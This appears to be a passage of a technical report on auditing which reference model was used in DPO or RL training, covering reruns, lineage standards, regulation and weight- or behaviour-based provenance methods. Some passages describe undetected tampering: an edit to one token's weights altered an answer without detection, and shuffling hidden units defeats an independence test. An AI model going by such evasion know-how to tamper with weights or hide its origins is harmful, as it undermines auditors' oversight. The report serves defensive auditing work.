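Trusted hardware could reduce the need to rely on the developer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement about which program ran on which inputs. For a DPO run, the statement could include the hashes of the training program and both models. An auditor would still have to read the program to find out which model it used as the reference. Spoczynski and Melara designed a system that combines GPU hashing with trusted hardware, but in October 2025 they listed the hardware-signed part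 as a future capability that depends on a new Intel technology. They report no measured overhead for a training run.

The most direct test is to repeat the run from the same checkpoint, on the same data, with A as the reference, and hash the resulting model. If the hash matches the released model's, the reference almost certainly had the same weights as A. The exception is a run with β = 0, where any candidate reference would give the same result.

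Repeating the whole run takes at least as much computing as the original. If the developer saved intermediate checkpoints along with the optimiser state, the auditor could repeat only the stretch between two of them. Liu and Tsai show that such spot checks are weak against rare tampering. If someone altered one of 1,000 stretches, an auditor who repeated ten of them would have a 1% chance of finding it. A wrong reference model is much easier to detect, because it would normally affect every stretch. Repeating one stretch might be enough, as long as the same calculation gives the same result each time.

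### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round the results of calculations, so the answer can depend on when they round and on the order of operations. For example, with three significant digits, a processor computing 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gets 0.01 if it rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 before subtracting, but 0.0088 if it does both operations in a single step and rounds only at the end. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between machines or even between runs. Training repeats such calculations an enormous number of times, and each update starts from the rounded results of the one before.

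Liu and Tsai measured this problem in something much simpler than training, the conversion of a model to 4-bit or similar formats. They used llama.cpp to convert the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer with a different type of processor. Each machine gave the same bytes every time, but with the default settings the two machines disagreed for three of the four formats. The cause was the choice between one rounding step and two. Turning off the single-step calculation made all four formats match, with no measurable loss of quality. (Perplexity, an error measure for next-token prediction, was 10.750 instead of 10.744.)

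Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files that other people had published. Among 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, none recorded everything their protocol required, because the format has no field for details such as the compiler. Files can sometimes still be reproduced without a complete record. Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four repositories that disclosed an unusual amount of detail. Using only what the model cards stated, they reproduced one. After they added the exact format of each tensor and the right rounding setting, seven matched on one type of processor and five on the other. They never reproduced the eighth, which came from an older version of llama.cpp whose output also depended on the publisher's processor. In their best attempt, 170 of its 339 tensors matched.

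One of Liu and Tsai's tests more closely resembles training. Some conversions use statistics about how important each weight is, which a program gathers by running the model over a set of texts. Liu and Tsai had the same model, texts and software version as the publisher, but none of the 186 sets of values they calculated matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using their values instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the converted model's 335 tensors. A DPO run also passes texts through a model and adds up the results, then changes the weights and repeats the process. Even with the reference model and every setting recorded, an auditor may therefore need matching hardware and software for an exact rerun. Training libraries offer settings that fix the order of calculations on a given machine, though these usually make training slower.

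If an exact match isn't possible, an auditor could repeat the run with each candidate reference and see which result is closest to the released model. This should resolve an honest mix-up between two checkpoints, provided the difference between them has a larger effect than rounding. It is weaker against deception, because accepting a near match leaves room to hide changes. In Liu and Tsai's 4-bit model, altering about two million randomly chosen weights by one step each would not exceed the differences they had to allow between honest conversions. Targeted changes needed far fewer weights. With small edits to the numbers that represent a single token, they got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change.

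## What lineage standards and tools record about a reference model

A hash can identify a reference checkpoint exactly, but a record must also link that checkpoint to the model it helped train and give its role in training. Hugging Face's model metadata, the bill-of-materials formats SPDX and CycloneDX, SLSA attestations and the experiment tracker MLflow can all record the weights that a model started from. A reference model whose weights differ from those starting weights is harder to record. Some of these systems can list it as an input to the run, others can include it only in free text, and none has a standard label for its role.

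### Derivation and influence

Derivation means that a developer copied an earlier model's weights and then changed them, for example by fine-tuning, quantizing or merging. Influence means that an earlier model affected the training without its weights being copied, for example by generating training text, filtering data, grading answers or supplying the probabilities for a KL penalty.

If the reference model is a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, a record of derivation is enough for an auditor to find the right file. A different checkpoint used as the reference influences training, but its weights never become part of the trained model. A standard that covers only derivation therefore omits that checkpoint, however much it changed the result.

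Influence also seems to be far more common than derivation, at least in what developers disclose. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a system in which an AI agent reads the papers, model cards and code for a release, traces the models and datasets behind it, and then does the same for each of those. For four unusually well-documented releases, including Olmo 3, the paper reports 1,654 links that a second AI model confirmed from the evidence. Only 28 of these (1.7%) were cases of one model taking its weights from another. Another 350 concerned operations such as generating or filtering training data. The developers hadn't known about some of the dependencies.

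Adhikesaven and colleagues count anything that affects a model's training or weights as a direct dependency, so a reference model qualifies. But their list of relation types has no entry for one. The list includes `trained_from`, `merged_from` and `quantized_from` for weights, and types such as `generated_by` and `filtered_by` for models that work on data. Olmo 3's developers used DPO, which needs a reference model, but a search by relation type would find that model only if it also had another role. The reference model could still appear in the free-text description that ModSleuth attaches to every link.

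In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) distinguish "model-weight provenance" from "model-mediated training influence", which covers models that generate synthetic data, labels, critiques, reasoning traces or reward signals. NVIDIA's Nemotron family shows why the distinction is useful. Of the 46 Nemotron models in one of their catalogues, 27 started from Qwen weights, nine from Llama weights and ten from NVIDIA's own, but even those ten may have learned from text that Qwen models generated. Chang and colleagues suggest that a bill of materials could list base checkpoints, synthetic-data generators, teachers and reward models, but their list doesn't include reference models.

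### One DPO run in five systems

Suppose a developer starts a DPO run from checkpoint A, passes checkpoint B to the trainer as the reference, sets β to 0.5 and releases the result as R. As in the earlier examples, A gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests and B to 20%. A complete record would link R to A as its starting checkpoint and to B as its reference model, and would identify the exact weights of both.

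| System | Field for A | Field for B | How it identifies exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model card | `base_model` | Free text only | Repository name, with no commit |
| SPDX 3 with the AI profile | `descendantOf` relationship | Free text in `informationAboutTraining`, or `hasInput` with the build profile | Hash of each component |
| CycloneDX | `pedigree.ancestors` | An input under `formulation`, with its role in free-form `properties` | Hash of each component |
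| SLSA provenance in an in-toto attestation | `resolvedDependencies` | `resolvedDependencies`, with its role in a free-form name or annotation | Hash of each dependency |
| MLflow | A parameter or tag | A parameter or tag with a name the developer chooses | Whatever the developer logs |

*ModelTables* (2025) describes Hugging Face's `base_model` field as declaring lineage through fine-tuning, adapters, quantization or merging. The developer could add B to the field, but a list of two models normally indicates a merge, so readers would conclude that R mixes the weights of both. The remaining option is to name B in the body of the model card.

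SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. SPDX's AI profile has a `hyperparameter` field that could hold β and a free-text field about training that could name B. With SPDX's build profile, a developer can also describe the DPO run as a build and attach both checkpoints through `hasInput`, but that relationship doesn't distinguish their roles. In CycloneDX, `pedigree.ancestors` is for components that R derives from, so it should list A but not B. B fits better under `formulation`, which describes the series of tasks that produced a component, with their inputs and outputs.

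An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made. The type that best suits this run comes from SLSA, a framework for securing software builds. Its list of dependencies can include both A and B, each with a hash and a name such as "reference model", but SLSA requires only a best effort to make that list complete. At SLSA's Build Level 3, the attestation must record every setting that a user passes to the build, which would capture B because the developer passed it explicitly. A script that leaves `ref_model` empty passes no such setting, so its attestation could meet the standard without identifying the reference.

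MLflow stores each run's settings as pairs of names and values. Hugging Face's MLflow integration fills these in from the training configuration, but DPOConfig has no field for the reference model, so the developer would have to log it separately. Newer versions of MLflow can record a model as an input to a run, but not what the model was for. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) point out in *Atlas* that similar trackers usually hold unauthenticated metadata. An auditor then has to trust that nobody edited the entry after an incident.

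Free-form labels are good enough for an auditor reading one record, but they work badly for an investigator who has found a fault in B and wants to find every model that used it as a reference. One team may have written "ref_model", another "anchor" and a third "KL baseline", so a search for one label would miss models recorded under the others.

Usually, one checkpoint is both the start and the reference. A system that lists each file once will then show that checkpoint as an ancestor or input whether or not the run had a KL penalty. The auditor needs β and the name of the loss to determine whether it did.

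### How often public models document their ancestry

Many public models have no record of their starting checkpoint. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) collected metadata for 1,922,385 Hugging Face models in August 2025, and 29.6% had a `base_model` tag. The share among models that have a parent must be higher, because the total includes models trained from scratch. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of the site's models had a model card. Together, the two figures suggest that a little under half of the cards name a base model, though the two studies didn't count exactly the same models.

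Hugging Face relies on the people who upload models to enter this information. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty. The reuse method is how someone made the model from its parent, such as fine-tuning or merging. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With the predictions added, the number of lineage chains with known reuse methods rose from 31,795 to 131,788. The predictions are useful for mapping the site but are weak evidence about any single model.

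Ajibode and colleagues define a parent as an initialization point, so their method would not look for a separate reference model. Configuration files sometimes preserve the starting checkpoint's name by accident. In their example, the `_name_or_path` setting for the chatbot bigjoedata/rockchatbot contains "microsoft/DialoGPT-small". DPO doesn't normally leave a similar trace of its reference model, because the released configuration belongs to the trained model.

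The text of a model card can identify the base model when the metadata field for it is empty. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) extracted the model names that remained in each card in 2,055 cases where the base was known and the structured metadata had been removed. The correct base was among those names in 54.3% of cases, and when it was, it was almost always the first model named. Choosing the first model named did about as well as a method that predicted the base from a graph of the site.

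A bill of materials generated from a model card can't contain much more than the card does. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to generate CycloneDX files for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the files had 19.5% of the expected model-card information. About 39% listed a dataset and 25% listed hyperparameters, but none had an entry for information about training. That gap probably comes more from the generator than from the cards, since many cards do describe training. A developer who relied on this tool could describe the reference model carefully in the card and still get a bill of materials that omits the description.

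None of these studies measured how often developers name a reference model, which would be hard to count without a standard field. Companies' internal records may be better, though Cisco says organisations often don't clearly record what they changed when they fine-tune a downloaded model. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of tools and processes for production systems and found that most covered isolated parts of a model's life.

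### Recording the inputs automatically with Atlas

A training program can record its inputs without relying on anyone to fill in a form. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel designed Atlas to do this for each step in a model's development, from preparing data to deployment, using a combination of hashes, signatures and trusted hardware.

1. When a pipeline is about to use a dataset or model, Atlas checks the signature on its record and compares its hash with an expected value. It also checks the record of how somebody made it, and follows its history as far back as the verifier's policy requires.
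2. The pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment. Atlas checks the hardware and software before the run, and tracks changes to the weights, hyperparameters and configuration during it.
3. At the end, Atlas hashes the outputs and signs a record of the whole operation with a key that the trusted hardware generated. Spoczynski and colleagues call this a transformation attestation.
4. The new record includes the hash of the attestation for every input that passed the checks. Each record therefore leads back to the ones before it.
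5. A log stores the records. The prototype's log extends Sigstore's Rekor.

The prototype works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines. It stores its records in C2PA, a format first widely adopted in digital photography and journalism to show where an image came from.

Spoczynski and colleagues don't discuss reference models, but Atlas should capture B in the example run because it hashes every model the pipeline takes in. An auditor could start from R and reach both A and B, and then the models and data behind each. An auditor could also trace the reference model from cached reference probabilities, because the cache would be a hashed input and its record would lead to the run that calculated it and the model that run used.

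Atlas would be less helpful when the training software obtains the reference model by switching off an adapter, because the reference then has no separate file. A signed list of inputs also proves only that B was an input to the run, not how the run used it.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two pipelines. In one, they fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and tracked it through to deployment. In the other, they fine-tuned a BGE reranker, which orders search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. Each training example contained a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one. They tracked versions of the reranker built on two base models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B.

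Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in every test, mostly from generating the records. Caching and parallel processing cut verification time by up to half compared with an unoptimised version. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also describe GPU attestation support as a remaining difficulty, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to the overhead of protecting a large language model's training across thousands of GPUs. Neither case study used preference training or a separate reference model.

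### Whether a KL penalty counts under Cisco's Constitution

Even a complete list of inputs doesn't show which of them are a model's ancestors. Cisco published its Model Provenance Constitution, a technical definition with no legal force, to settle such questions. Under this definition, two models share provenance only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Each link can be training from a checkpoint, distillation from a teacher, a mechanical change such as quantization or merging, or an exact copy. A shared architecture, tokenizer, dataset or training objective isn't enough.

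It is surprising that distillation is included, because the student doesn't copy the teacher's weights. Chang and colleagues explain that only formal distillation counts, and that training on another model's synthetic data alone currently doesn't. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes classic distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities through a KL divergence, from a synthetic-data version, in which the student learns from the teacher's written answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

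A KL penalty is mathematically very close to classic distillation. Suppose the reward is the same number, $c$, for every answer. The penalised objective is then

$$c-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and training can raise it only by making the model match the reference. A model that began at A, with a 1% rate of harmful answers, would end at B's 20%. It would have learned B's behaviour in the same way that a student learns a teacher's. A reward that varies between answers changes the target to B's probabilities reweighted by that reward, but B still supplies the probabilities. DeepSeek-V4's developers distilled more than ten teachers by minimising a sum of KL divergences. If they had added a small reward to that sum, it would be odd to say that the teachers were no longer ancestors.

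The best argument against counting the penalty as provenance is that Chang and colleagues class models that produce reward signals as influence instead. Many RL programs subtract the KL penalty from the reward before updating the model, so the reference model, B, helps produce the reward signal. On this reading, B belongs with reward models and graders.

There is also no natural cut-off for how strong a KL penalty must be to count as a derivation. Chang and colleagues write that a qualifying derivation either occurred or did not, so if every KL penalty qualified, a run with β = 0.001 would create the same link as full distillation, even though the reference might have had almost no effect on the result.

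The argument for inclusion is weaker for DPO than for reinforcement learning. DPO uses the reference model's probabilities only for the two answers in each pair. If people were evenly split over which answer was better, the loss would be lowest when the trained model's odds between the two equalled the reference's, which resembles distillation. But with the usual single label per pair, the loss has no such minimum.

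Cisco's exclusion for a shared training objective covers two models trained towards the same kind of goal, such as predicting the next token. It doesn't settle the case of a reference model, whose probabilities are a term in the objective of the model being trained.

A strong KL penalty in a long RL run seems hard to separate from distillation in principle. But Cisco's Constitution would probably leave R and B unlinked, because its rule for ambiguous cases is to treat two models as independent. It also requires evidence for a link, in the form of official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative analysis by a third party. If the developer never recorded B, no documentation would meet that standard, even if everyone agreed that a KL penalty counts.

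Cisco chose this default because a false link can lead to a licensing accusation or a false security alert. That concern is reasonable, since Liu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as the reference for a Mistral model, and the broader reading would make Llama 3 an ancestor of that model. But Llama 3's licence might matter even without a provenance link. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that the licence forbids using the model's output or results to improve other language models. Whether a reference model's log-probabilities count as "output or results" is an open question.

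In an incident investigation, missing a link is the more serious mistake. If B turned out to have a dangerous fault, an investigator who searched only for models that share provenance with B could overlook R. The investigator would also need records of influence, whether or not Cisco's definition covers the KL penalty.

### Documentation duties in the EU and the United States

As of late 2026, neither the main EU rules nor the main US guidance mentions reference models by name. Several documents cover training methods in terms broad enough to include a KL penalty, but they don't require developers to identify the weights the penalty was measured against.

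| Rule or guidance | What it covers about ancestry | Separate reference model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training methods, key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for | Its role, arguably |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same, plus a detailed description of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning | Its role, probably |
| EU code of practice, documentation form | Earlier models on the market that the provider modified or fine-tuned | No |
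| NIST's generative AI profile (voluntary) | How a developer adapted a pretrained model | Not specifically |

The AI Act's documentation duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, so most of it never becomes public. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement. A KL penalty is part of what training optimises, so a careful provider would mention it in the documentation. But a sentence such as "we penalised divergence from the SFT model" might well meet the requirement without identifying the checkpoint.

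The code of practice includes a documentation form with a field for model dependencies. The field wouldn't cover B, because the developer didn't modify B to make R, and B was an internal checkpoint that never went on the market. A public model that another company used as its reference still wouldn't be covered, because nobody modified or fine-tuned it. The form also has a field for evidence of the released model's authenticity, such as a hash, but that hash identifies R.

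The Act also requires a public summary of training content, and the Commission's template for it covers synthetic data and the models that generated it. A teacher model that generated training text should therefore appear in the summary, but a reference model that supplied only probabilities would not.

Many DPO runs on someone else's model create no duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and preference training rarely comes close to that.

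The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring or medicine, but those rules don't yet apply. The documentation for a high-risk system must describe pretrained systems from third parties and how the provider "used, integrated or modified" them. "Used" is broader than the wording in the code's form. It would probably cover a reference model from another company, but it would not cover an internal checkpoint.

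The closest guidance in the United States is voluntary. The generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that organisations document how they adapted pretrained models, including adjustments to parameters. It also notes that access to the untuned model helps determine whether a behaviour came from the original weights or from later training. This is a good reason to keep the starting checkpoint, but not a separate reference model. NIST's guidance on secure software development for generative AI also recommends tracking the provenance of a model and its components. Whether a reference model counts as a component depends on whether the term covers models that only influenced training or just those from which the final model was derived. The technical standards differ on the same point.

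Government buyers may eventually ask for more lineage information. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, a US procurement agency, drafted a contract clause on the origin of AI models. *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* (Stemler and Fordyce) defines a model's origin as who built it, its training data and its upstream sources. A reference model could reasonably count as an upstream source, but suppliers could disclose it only if they had recorded it.

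## Inferring a model's ancestry from its weights and behaviour

If nobody recorded the reference checkpoint, an auditor can still compare the released model with possible ancestors. Published methods are good at identifying a model's family, and some can identify its direct parent. But they are designed to find the model whose weights the developer started from, which may not be the reference checkpoint. No published test appears to have identified a reference checkpoint that wasn't also the starting checkpoint.

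### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit compares the weights of two models using five signals. Two of them concern embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens.

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | The geometric relationships between the embeddings of different tokens |
| Embedding norm distribution | The sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how often words appeared in training |
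| Norm layer fingerprint | The small layers that rescale numbers as they pass through the network |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | A sample of the weights themselves, layer by layer |

These signals survive fine-tuning because fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to the existing weights. The last signal uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If fine-tuning adds a change one-tenth the size of the original weights and at right angles to them, the cosine between the old and new weights is $1/\sqrt{1+0.1^2}\approx 0.995$. For two unrelated lists of a million weights, it would typically be about 0.001. According to Cisco, the embedding geometry and the rescaling layers also stay stable under fine-tuning.

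The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 separating related from unrelated models. Cisco tested it on 111 pairs, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. In all four, a developer had drastically restructured the model, either by distilling 12 layers into four of half the width or by rebuilding the whole vocabulary before further pretraining on specialised text.

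The four errors were presumably related pairs that the kit missed, which would mean no false alarms among the 56 unrelated pairs. Even so, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. The kit can also scan a database of about 150 base models for a match, and at a 5% rate a scan would return seven or eight false matches. Cisco built the kit, chose the pairs and ran the test itself, and it is unclear from its announcement whether it used the same pairs to calibrate the relative importance of the five signals. An independent test would therefore be more convincing.

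The kit can also classify two models as related without reading their weights, because their architecture specifications are identical. An auditor should still compare the weights, since a developer can train new weights using another model's architecture.

### Qwen's resemblance to Nemotron

In August 2026, Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour, tested whether a model's origins remain detectable after another company has trained and renamed it. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents their mixed origins.

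VAIL's method runs a model on fixed input tokens and uses the resulting logits to build a linear approximation of how the model turns inputs into outputs. The fingerprint consists of the sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs. For each of 46 Nemotron models, the researchers counted how many of the 100 most similar models in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159 were Qwen models. They did the same with the Model Provenance Kit for 37 Nemotron models, using the 15 nearest neighbours of each in a catalogue of 184.

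| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (range) | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 28.1% (0–54%) | 20.9% (7–33%) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 20.4% (1–38%) | 11.9% (7–33%) |
| Llama weights | 3.9% (0–18%) | 0.0% (0%) |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *14.9%* | *12.0%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documentation predicts. When the researchers shuffled the shares among the groups 100,000 times, an ordering as clear as the real one appeared once for the behavioural results and never for the weight results. The evidence is somewhat weaker than those odds imply, because many Nemotron models come from the same development series.

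The averages are much more informative about groups than about single models. One Nemotron model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours by behaviour, while one built on NVIDIA's own weights had 38. An auditor with only a neighbour count couldn't tell whether a model was built on Qwen or on NVIDIA's own weights.

Chang and colleagues say that similarity doesn't prove derivation. Two models can resemble each other because they learned from the same data, teacher or reward model. NVIDIA's own models may be an example, since they have more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average when compared by behaviour, but not when compared by weights. Training on Qwen-generated text could explain the difference, but so could the use of different catalogues and fingerprints in the two comparisons. In its summary of the study, Cisco suggests using fingerprints to decide which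 models to investigate further.

### Finding a model's parent

The lineage-attestation method of Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, asks a narrower question: whether a developer fine-tuned one particular model from another. It starts by constructing a third model from the difference between the two:

$$\theta_\Delta=\theta_0+\theta_P-\theta_C$$

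Here $\theta_P$ is the supposed parent's weights, $\theta_C$ is the child's, and $\theta_0$ is the weights the parent's own training started from. The constructed model is meant to contain whatever the child lost or changed. The equation can be applied to any two models of the same shape, so applying it to the weights does not prove ancestry. The test is whether the models' *behaviour* adds up in the same way.

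1. The auditor gives the same 300 prompts to the parent, the child and the constructed model, and collects five answers to each.
2. The parent model converts all the answers into vectors.
3. A small network, trained beforehand on known parent–child pairs, combines the child's vectors with the constructed model's.
4. If the result is close enough to the parent's own vector, the method accepts the claimed relationship.

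Among models descended from Llama-3.1-8B, the method recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the figures were 99% and 1%, and for 20 models from four other families they were 98–99% and 1–3%. The researchers also prove that only true descendants can pass, but the proof assumes that the difference between unrelated models lacks the structure needed to pass, so the experiments are better evidence.

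Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, describe a method that needs much less access. They put 971 multiple-choice questions to a model, make 13 small edits to each question, and record how the probabilities of the options A to D shift. These shifts tend to be in the same direction for closely related models. For each of 22 models, they ranked up to 19 possible parents, including siblings and more distant ancestors. The documented parent ranked first for all 22 models, compared with 15 for the best earlier method they tried. With so few models, the true success rate could still be as low as 87%.

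Neither method reconstructs a whole family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) introduces a method for this called TRACE-Edge, which is unrelated to the TRACE method for detecting harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants inherit some of that increase. A child should therefore differ from its parent on one task, but from its grandparent on two. Across 25 small trees, TRACE-Edge found the right parent 74% of the time, against about 17% for guessing in a typical tree. It assumes that the auditor has every model in the tree and knows all the tasks, which is unlikely when records are missing.

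### Testing for independent training

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from separate random weights. The test relies on the order of the hidden units in each layer, which is arbitrary because reordering the units along with their connections does not change the model's outputs. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, and ordinary training preserves the initial order.

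The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models have a common origin, each unit usually pairs with the one in the same position; otherwise the pairing is random. With only ten units, an unrelated model would have a chance of about 1 in 3.6 million of matching the whole order, and real layers have thousands of units.

This gives an exact p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this well. An auditor who flags pairs with p-values below 1% will wrongly flag 1% of independent pairs, and can choose a far stricter limit. The test found all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the Llama-7B architecture. These included pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens.

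Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat the test by shuffling the model's hidden units. A second version pairs the two models' hidden units twice, using two sets of activations that any such shuffle should affect identically, and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works across different architectures. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It doesn't give an exact p-value, although its results behaved like p-values on 141 independent pairs of models.

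An auditor without the weights may be able to infer a model's ancestry from the order of the training data. Language models memorize later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that this pattern survives fine-tuning. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models against the data order of their base models and got p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. They also found strong evidence that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated.

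| Method | What an auditor needs | What a positive result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Kit | Both models' weights | A common origin |
| Shang and colleagues | Both models' weights, the parent's initial weights and known pairs for training | A probable parent |
| Zeng and colleagues | Probabilities of four answer options, for about 13,600 inputs per model | The most similar candidate |
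| Ogawa and colleagues | Token probabilities from every model in the tree, and example data for each task | The most likely family tree |
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Training that wasn't independent |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities, and the suspected ancestor's training data in order | Dependence on that training run |

None of these methods is designed to identify a reference model. Whether they can do so depends on how that model relates to the weights the developer copied.

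### If the anchor was the starting checkpoint

Cha and Cho call anchoring to the initial SFT model the "de facto standard" and give InstructGPT and Claude as examples. When a run follows this practice, an auditor who identifies the parent model has also identified the reference checkpoint.

Researchers have tested methods for finding an aligned model's parent. Zeng and colleagues' 22 correct answers are relevant, and Shang and colleagues' models include TwinLlama-3.1-8B and its DPO-trained child. Cisco reports that its kit recognised every ordinary derivative in its benchmark, including models that had undergone alignment training. But the same match would appear if the run had no KL penalty or used another model as the reference. The auditor has to use common practice, or a training log in which the implicit rewards start at zero, to infer that the parent was also the reference.

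A match may also fail to identify the exact weights. Zeng and colleagues didn't record which revisions of the public repositories they had downloaded, so their results identify parents only by repository name. Sometimes the true parent isn't the published base model. *Coopshift* notes that the parent listed for the SFT release of SmolLM2, a small open model, has an 8,000-token context and is not the published base model that the study evaluated. A method that ranks candidates will still put one first even if the true parent is not among them.

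### If the anchor was a sibling checkpoint

Suppose a developer started DPO from step 1,000 of an SFT run but used step 1,300 as the reference. The independence test would show that the released model is related to both checkpoints, and to every other model in the family. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a parent from a common ancestor. The Model Provenance Kit would probably have the same difficulty, because two checkpoints 300 steps apart have almost identical weights.

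Most published tests on siblings use models that differ more than this. When Zeng and colleagues pooled all their comparisons, a true parent outscored models from other families 100% of the time, but a relative from the same family only 90% of the time. Shang and colleagues used siblings in place of grandparents in their Llama experiments, where a true parent outscored a more distant relation 97.7% of the time. But those siblings were trained on different datasets.

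Kuditipudi and colleagues studied the closest case to this one. AI2 had finished pretraining OLMo 2 three times from the same point, using the same 50 billion tokens in a different order each time. The researchers tried to identify which of the three checkpoints had generated a 640-token sample of text. The median p-value was about 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion one, but a quarter of trials gave p-values above 0.14 and 0.06 respectively. The text came directly from the checkpoints, so the test doesn't show whether the difference would still be detectable after DPO.

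All these tests concern which sibling the model *came from*. Nobody appears to have tested the rest of this case, so what follows is reasoning. An auditor with the weights could probably identify step 1,000 as the starting checkpoint by measuring which candidate is closer to the released model. If DPO moved the weights a distance of 1, and the two candidates are 0.5 apart at right angles to that movement, the released model is 1 from its starting checkpoint and about 1.12 from the other candidate. The comparison could fail if DPO moved the weights in the same direction as the extra SFT steps.

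The step-1,300 checkpoint is harder to find because its weights never became part of the released model. It influenced training only through its probabilities. If the reward is unknown, different candidates can fit the same released model, as anchors A, B and C did in the earlier example. To rule out candidates, the auditor needs to know something about the real reward.

Pairs of answers that earned the same reward would be especially useful, because a fully trained model keeps the reference model's odds between them, whatever the strength of the penalty. Suppose the step 1,000 checkpoint gives two such answers the same probability, and the step 1,300 checkpoint prefers one of them by three to two. A fully trained model anchored to step 1,300 would also prefer that answer by three to two. An auditor with the original grader could collect thousands of these pairs and see which candidate's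 odds best match the trained model's.

Real training stops before the optimum, so the released model's odds would probably still reflect the starting checkpoint to some extent. The difference between the candidates may also be too small to detect. When Pan and colleagues swapped two closely related reference models, benchmark scores changed by a point or less. The method would be most likely to work after a long reinforcement learning run with a strong, fixed penalty. Ordinary DPO data is less suitable because each pair normally has a preferred response.

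### If the anchor was an unrelated model

Liu and colleagues trained mistral-7b with Llama 3 70B as the reference. An auditor who compared the trained model's weights with Llama 3's should conclude that the two models were unrelated. The auditor would be right that no weights were copied, but would not discover that Llama 3 was the reference.

The nearest tests involve distillation, which doesn't copy weights either. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared weights in small networks and GPT-2. Its score perfectly separated descendants from a mixed group of independent and distilled models. Zhu and colleagues likewise define a distilled model as independent of its teacher.

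The exact version of the independence test can't detect an unrelated anchor, however large β is. Reordering the anchor's hidden units wouldn't change its outputs, so training would produce the same model. The released model therefore contains no information about the order of the anchor's units, which is the only thing the test can detect.

Behaviour is more promising. Shang and colleagues tried to recognise descendants of an image classifier after an attacker had distilled them into a different architecture. They distilled each student back into the original architecture and then applied their usual test. It detected 76% of the students when student accuracy was 65%, but only 36% when accuracy fell to 49%. A model's influence can therefore be detected even when its weights were not copied. But these were not language models, and a KL penalty combined with a reward may leave a weaker trace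 than distillation does.

Comparing equally rewarded answers might also work better here than with sibling models, because unrelated models differ more. The auditor would first have to think to test the right model, which could be any public or internal model. A resemblance to Llama 3 could also come from training on text that Llama 3 generated, or from using Llama 3 as a grader.

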